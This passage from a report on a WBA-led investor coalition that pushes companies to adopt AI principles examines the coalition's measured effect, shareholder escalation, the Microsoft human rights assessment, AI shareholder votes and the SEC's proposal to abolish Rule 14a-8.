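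Some companies also told the coalition privately that pressure from investors had started or sped up their work on principles. This is the most direct evidence of influence, because it comes from the people who made the decision. But WBA does not say which companies or how many told it this, and a company has some reason to flatter its shareholders by telling them they were persuasive.

Nine companies published their first AI principles in 2025, which allows a rough test of the engagement's effect. Six were on the investors' list. Of these, HCL, Logitech, ServiceNow and Tele2 had responded to the investors, while MTN and Analog Devices had not. The investors never targeted the other three, Digital Realty Trust, e& and Kyocera.

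Targeted companies seem to have published principles at a higher rate than the others. In September 2023, 47 of the 77 targets had no principles, compared with 101 of the other 123 companies. WBA does not identify the 19 companies that published in 2024. Even if none of them was a target, 6 of the 47 targets without principles (13%) published in 2025, compared with 3 of the 82 other companies still without them (4%). If some of the 19 were targets, the gap is wider.

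Nine companies are too few to show whether the engagement led them to publish, and the investors did not choose their targets at random. The investors tend to own large, prominent companies, which also face more questions from customers and regulators. HCL and ServiceNow are the most suggestive cases, since both answered the investors but not WBA's researchers. Analog Devices published without answering either group.

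Companies also faced other strong pressures throughout the engagement. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition's launch, and dozens of technology companies rushed to add generative AI to their products. In 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act and China introduced rules for generative AI. Any of these could have led a company to write down its principles, even without a letter from shareholders. Companies outside the coalition's list also acted. NEC made AI that respects human rights its top sustainability priority, and LG Electronics began to publish separate reports on its accountability for AI.

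ChatGPT's launch cannot explain the increase that came before it, though, and regulation may have made the investors' work easier. A company that expects a new law has a reason to listen when shareholders ask about it. In such a case, the coalition may have led the company to disclose a year or two earlier than it otherwise would have. That is still a result, but WBA's totals would overstate it.

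WBA has not compared the targets with a control group of similar companies that nobody contacted. Such a group would be hard to find, because in 2022 WBA wrote to all 130 companies that had no AI principles. A comparison between targets and other companies can therefore show only what the investors added to WBA's letters.

WBA's 2025 review of its coalitions does not fill this gap, because WBA's staff based it on interviews and watching meetings. They concluded that the AI coalition had benefited from a simple, well-defined goal. An earlier WBA coalition on regenerative agriculture had struggled because its members could not agree on what the term meant, and investors stayed away. The review also found that as coalitions grow, some members leave the work to others. Some interviewees thought a small, committed group was often more effective than a large, passive one.

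Their view may partly explain why the coalition's growth has not brought faster results. It had about twice as many investors in 2025 as in 2022 and had nearly doubled its list of targets, yet fewer companies published principles for the first time that year than in 2024. The remaining companies may be harder to persuade, and WBA also warns that weaker regulation in the United States and the EU is easing the pressure on them. WBA could help separate these explanations by naming the 44 original targets and saying when investors first contacted each one and when it published its principles.

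## What investors can do when a company does not answer

Investors who get no reply can increase the pressure in stages, a process they call escalation. They usually start with a private letter and reminders, then ask for a meeting. If that fails, they can write to the chair or ask to meet directors. After that they can name the company in public, vote against the directors they hold responsible, or file a resolution for all shareholders to vote on. Some investors eventually sell their shares, but they then lose their vote, and an index fund generally has to keep the shares while the company is in the index.

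Voting against a director is fairly easy because investors already receive a ballot. Filing a resolution takes more work. In the United States, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the documents they send out before the annual meeting. An investor can qualify by holding USD 25,000 of shares for one year or USD 2,000 for three. Most such proposals do not bind the board even if they pass, but shareholders vote on them and the results are public.

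The coalition has mostly kept to letters and meetings. It went further in December 2025, when WBA published a report naming the companies that had not answered. In the report, WBA also called for "more deliberate escalation strategies" and suggested formal talks with boards, public naming and shareholder resolutions. It thought resolutions suited very influential companies with little disclosure and clear evidence of risk or harm. It did not suggest voting against directors.

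In January 2026, WBA again named companies, listing six prominent ones without AI principles and adding that some of them had persistently ignored investors. It did not say which, but the December list shows that it meant Oracle and Spotify. In July 2026, WBA described the investors' work only as engagement and mentioned no votes or resolutions. Members may have gone further under their own names, but WBA has announced no stronger step by the coalition. Public naming alone probably does little harm to a company like Apple or Nvidia.

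### How shareholders obtained Microsoft's assessment

Microsoft's human rights impact assessment, which WBA holds up as a model, began with a shareholder resolution. In June 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, asked Microsoft's board to commission an independent review of how the company applied its human rights policy to government contracts. The order and its allies objected to Microsoft's work for US immigration agencies and to the surveillance system it had developed for the New York police. Two advocacy groups, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and Open MIC, helped develop the proposal. Boston Common, which later became one of the coalition's lead investors, co-filed a separate proposal at Microsoft on a similar subject, according to Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*.

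Microsoft agreed in October 2021 to commission and publish the review, and the order withdrew its proposal before the annual meeting in November. Investors often make this kind of bargain. The company avoids a public vote, and the investors get a firm commitment, which a non-binding vote cannot give them.

The shareholders expected the review to cover Microsoft's active contracts with the immigration and border agencies, of which there were at least 16. But Foley Hoag, the law firm that Microsoft hired, explains in *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) that it did not examine any specific contracts because it considered them too numerous and too confidential. It also left out sales to the military, which the resolution had expressly included, after Microsoft's executives argued that including these sales would make the study too broad.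 Foley Hoag discussed this with about twenty civil society representatives, many of whom were disappointed.

The firm worked on the study from March 2022 to April 2023. It read Microsoft's policies and internal documents, spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed more than fifty people, including eleven senior executives. It then applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which a company's duties depend on how closely it is involved in a harm. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it. If its products are only "directly linked" to the harm, it should use its influence to reduce the harm but need not provide a remedy itself.

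Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft had caused harm. It saw the company mostly as the supplier of a platform on which others build their own software. Microsoft was more closely involved when its consultants had helped develop a product, as they had for the New York police. In those cases, Foley Hoag thought Microsoft had at least a duty to reduce any harm, and advised it to consider helping to remedy actual harm. It also advised Microsoft to consult civil society on the design and use of its products and to state its human rights expectations in its contracts.

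Open MIC supported these recommendations but called the results "extremely disappointing". Its *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector* objected most to the finding that Microsoft could "at most" be directly linked to harm from its Azure cloud services. Foley Hoag did not cite the UN human rights office's guidance for technology companies on this question. Under that guidance, a company can contribute to harm through how it designs or markets a product, or by ignoring risks it should have known about. On that reading, Microsoft might owe some victims a remedy. Open MIC also noted that the study came out in June 2023, although Microsoft had promised it by late 2022.

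The order's resolution therefore led to a detailed public study, which no letter from the coalition has yet done. But once the order withdrew the resolution, the shareholders had little power over the study's scope.

Military customers became an issue again in 2025, when press reports alleged that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's cloud and AI products in Gaza. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* acknowledges that employees and shareholders raised concerns. Shareholders then asked Microsoft to report on how well its human rights checks prevent customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. The proposal won 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Fifty-nine shareholders backed the call for better checks in a public appeal to fellow investors carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource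 Centre. They complained that Microsoft had never confirmed whether it had assessed its military contracts.

### AI resolutions at the companies that stayed silent

Shareholders have filed a growing number of AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but average support has fallen. It was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. Average support for all US shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026). That average includes many proposals on corporate governance, which usually get more support than social ones.

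Support for AI proposals filed in both 2025 and 2026 hardly changed, so shareholders did not necessarily lose interest in AI. Average support fell partly because some of the other proposals did badly. A request that Alphabet make its audit committee responsible for AI won 3.7% of the vote, and a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon won almost nothing. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to tell a board how to organise its oversight unless the filer has identified a clear problem.

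| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, estimate without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Report on risks from the data used for AI | 9.9% | 10.2% | 26% |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from the data used for AI | 12.4% | 12.3% | 26% |
| Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | does not apply |
| Alphabet | Similar climate report | no figure | 7.4% | 16% |
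| Meta | Similar climate report | no figure | 6.9% | 18% |
| Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | no figure | 3.7% | 8% |

The last column matters because the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares with ten votes each. At the time of the 2026 meetings, these shares gave them 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they owned less than 20% of either company by value. The estimates assume that the founders voted against every proposal and that all other shareholders voted. On those assumptions, the 10.2% in favour of the data proposal at Meta came from the 39.2% of votes that the founder did not control, so about 26% of those votes supported it.

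The founders of Meta and Alphabet can defeat any resolution at their companies, and their votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject twice in the past five years and support was below 15% the second time. Both companies could therefore leave out the data proposal in 2027, even though about a quarter of their outside shareholders seem to have supported it.

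Apple has no such shares, and an AI proposal won much more support there. In February 2024 the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal was close to the coalition's own request and won 37.5% of the vote. Shareholders rejected a proposal on AI data in 2025. At the 2026 meeting, the only item outside routine governance and pay concerned China, according to AppleInsider.

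The coalition cannot take credit for these votes, because the AI data proposals at Meta and Alphabet came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that is not a member. SOC Investment Group, also not a member, has filed new proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* says the proposals request figures on AI revenue and the revenue needed to justify AI spending, which have little to do with human rights. In 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal about human rights due diligence, which is much closer to the coalition's demands, but only 4.2% of votes were in favour. Without the founder's votes, the figure would be about 11%.

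Investors can vote against directors without filing anything. Corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that John Elkann won 82.7% of the vote at Meta's 2026 meeting, the lowest result of any director. If the founder backed him, about 44% of the other votes did not. The results do not show why, and AI may have had nothing to do with it. Still, dissatisfied shareholders seem more willing to oppose a director than to support a human rights proposal.

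### The legal limits on collective pressure

The coalition's terms make joint escalation difficult. Under WBA's disclaimer in the PRI case study, each member votes as it sees fit and cannot claim to represent the others without their written consent. A member can file a resolution at Meta, for example, but cannot present it as the demand of 64 investors unless the others agree.

American law gives investors reason to be careful. An investor with more than 5% of a company's shares must report its stake, and it can use a short form only if it is not trying to influence control of the company. Investors who agree to act together can count as one holder toward the 5%. Under stricter guidance that the SEC's staff issued in February 2025, a large investor can still explain its views to a company, but it may lose the right to the short form if it makes its support for directors depend on the company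 doing what it asks. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily stopped meeting with companies after the guidance came out.

Supporters of the guidance argue that other shareholders should know when a very large holder is trying to steer a company, especially if that holder is voting shares bought with other people's money. Many investors reply that talking puts little pressure on a company if they can't say what they will do when it refuses. Few if any of the coalition's members own 5% of a company like Amazon, so the guidance limits them mainly if they act as a group. The guidance may also make the biggest index managers, whose votes the coalition lacks, even less likely to join.

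The SEC has gone further on resolutions. In the past, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed. Since November 2025, the staff have declined to answer most of these requests. In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Alphabet tried to exclude one and Meta none, so not all companies took advantage of the change. Across the market, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before.

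On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether shareholders can put a proposal on the ballot. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (SEC, 2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the SEC and intrudes on state law. It also argues, on policy grounds, that the rule has discouraged states and companies from developing their own arrangements, and that shareholders use the rule to influence their dealings with companies in ways its drafters did not intend.

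The Microsoft case illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. The order used a proposal to start a negotiation and withdrew it once it had a deal. The SEC sees such bargaining as a departure from the rule's purpose, which was to let shareholders vote. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, told the SEC in November that prompting such dialogue is one of the rule's main benefits. Other investors have petitioned for modest changes instead, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*. They want the SEC's staff to resume reviewing exclusions and to end the requirement for paper copies.

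The two sides also disagree about costs. The SEC expects companies to save about USD 39.6 million a year, or roughly USD 49,000 per proposal. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) objects that the SEC puts no dollar value on the benefits. He cites research that links the passing of a governance proposal to a 1.3% gain in the share price beyond what the market would predict. This weakens the SEC's calculation, but it offers little support for AI resolutions, which cover different subjects and have not come near a majority at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

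Two smaller changes would affect investors who try to work around the loss of the rule. If a shareholder raised a proposal at the meeting itself, management could cast the votes other shareholders had entrusted to it against the proposal, unless those shareholders had ticked a box to forbid this. The SEC would also stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation, the filings in which investors urge others to vote a certain way without collecting their votes. The 59 Microsoft shareholders made their appeal in such a notice.

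The comment period ended on 20 November 2026, and the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season. Abolishing the rule would mainly weaken investors' position at American companies, which include the hyperscalers that have ignored the coalition. Investors could still write letters, name companies and vote against directors.

### Other investors with similar requests

Several other groups write to the same companies. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network of responsible investors, bases its requests on the Ranking Digital Rights index, which scores large technology and telecoms companies on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. The alliance asks companies to improve their human rights checks and disclose more about how they handle personal data and online speech. Access Now uses the same index in a civil society campaign, and WBA cites the two efforts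 as a model for the parallel work it recommends. The coalition's investors have also used the index's questions in a few of their own dialogues with companies.

Candriam's initiative on facial recognition, which began in 2021 and later merged into the coalition, was narrower. It asked companies to disclose how accurate their systems were and where they got their images, to vet customers before selling to them, and to give people a way to complain. A company could meet all these requests and still have no general AI principles.

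The coalition's four observers include the Investor Alliance, the Emerging Markets Investor Alliance and Corporance, a Spanish firm that advises shareholders on voting. Observer status is meant to reduce duplicate requests, but it does not oblige anyone to drop a request or send a joint letter. Companies may soon hear from more groups. In January 2026 the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and the non-profit Partnership on AI presented new efforts to bring investors and companies together on AI governance, according to NationSwell's *Building Trust in AI* (2026).

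A very large investor can do much of this alone. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In 2023 it published its expectations on AI. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to explain how their systems work and manage the risks, including privacy and discrimination risks. The fund usually announces its votes five days before a meeting, so the company and its other shareholders know how it will vote. It backed the 2024 AI resolution at Apple. Most members of the coalition have far smaller stakes, so a vote they announced alone would get less attention.

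### Research on coordinated engagement

Academic research gives some support for investors working together. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied 2,152 engagements by one large asset manager with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager achieved its aim in 18% of them. On environmental and social issues, it succeeded more often when it worked with other investors. Companies that cared about their reputation were also more likely to agree. Share prices did better than expected after successful engagements and showed no unusual change after failed ones.

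In a later paper, *Coordinated Engagements* (2021), the same three economists studied investors who had worked together through PRI's network. They found that having one investor lead the dialogue while others supported it was effective, and the coalition works the same way. Lead investors tended to come from the target company's country and to have more money at stake in the company, and a local lead improved the chances of success.

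*Collective Action and Governance Activism* (Doidge, Dyck and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about the Canadian Coalition for Good Governance, a group of large Canadian institutional investors. Companies the group met privately were more likely to change how they elected directors and to give shareholders a vote on executive pay. But these requests were easier to define than good AI governance, and the group's members were major shareholders in their home market.

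The coalition has copied the structure that worked in these studies, but it lacks some of the conditions under which it worked. Only one of its four lead investors, Boston Common, is American, and it is a small firm, so the coalition has no local lead investor with a large stake in Amazon, Alphabet, Apple or Meta.
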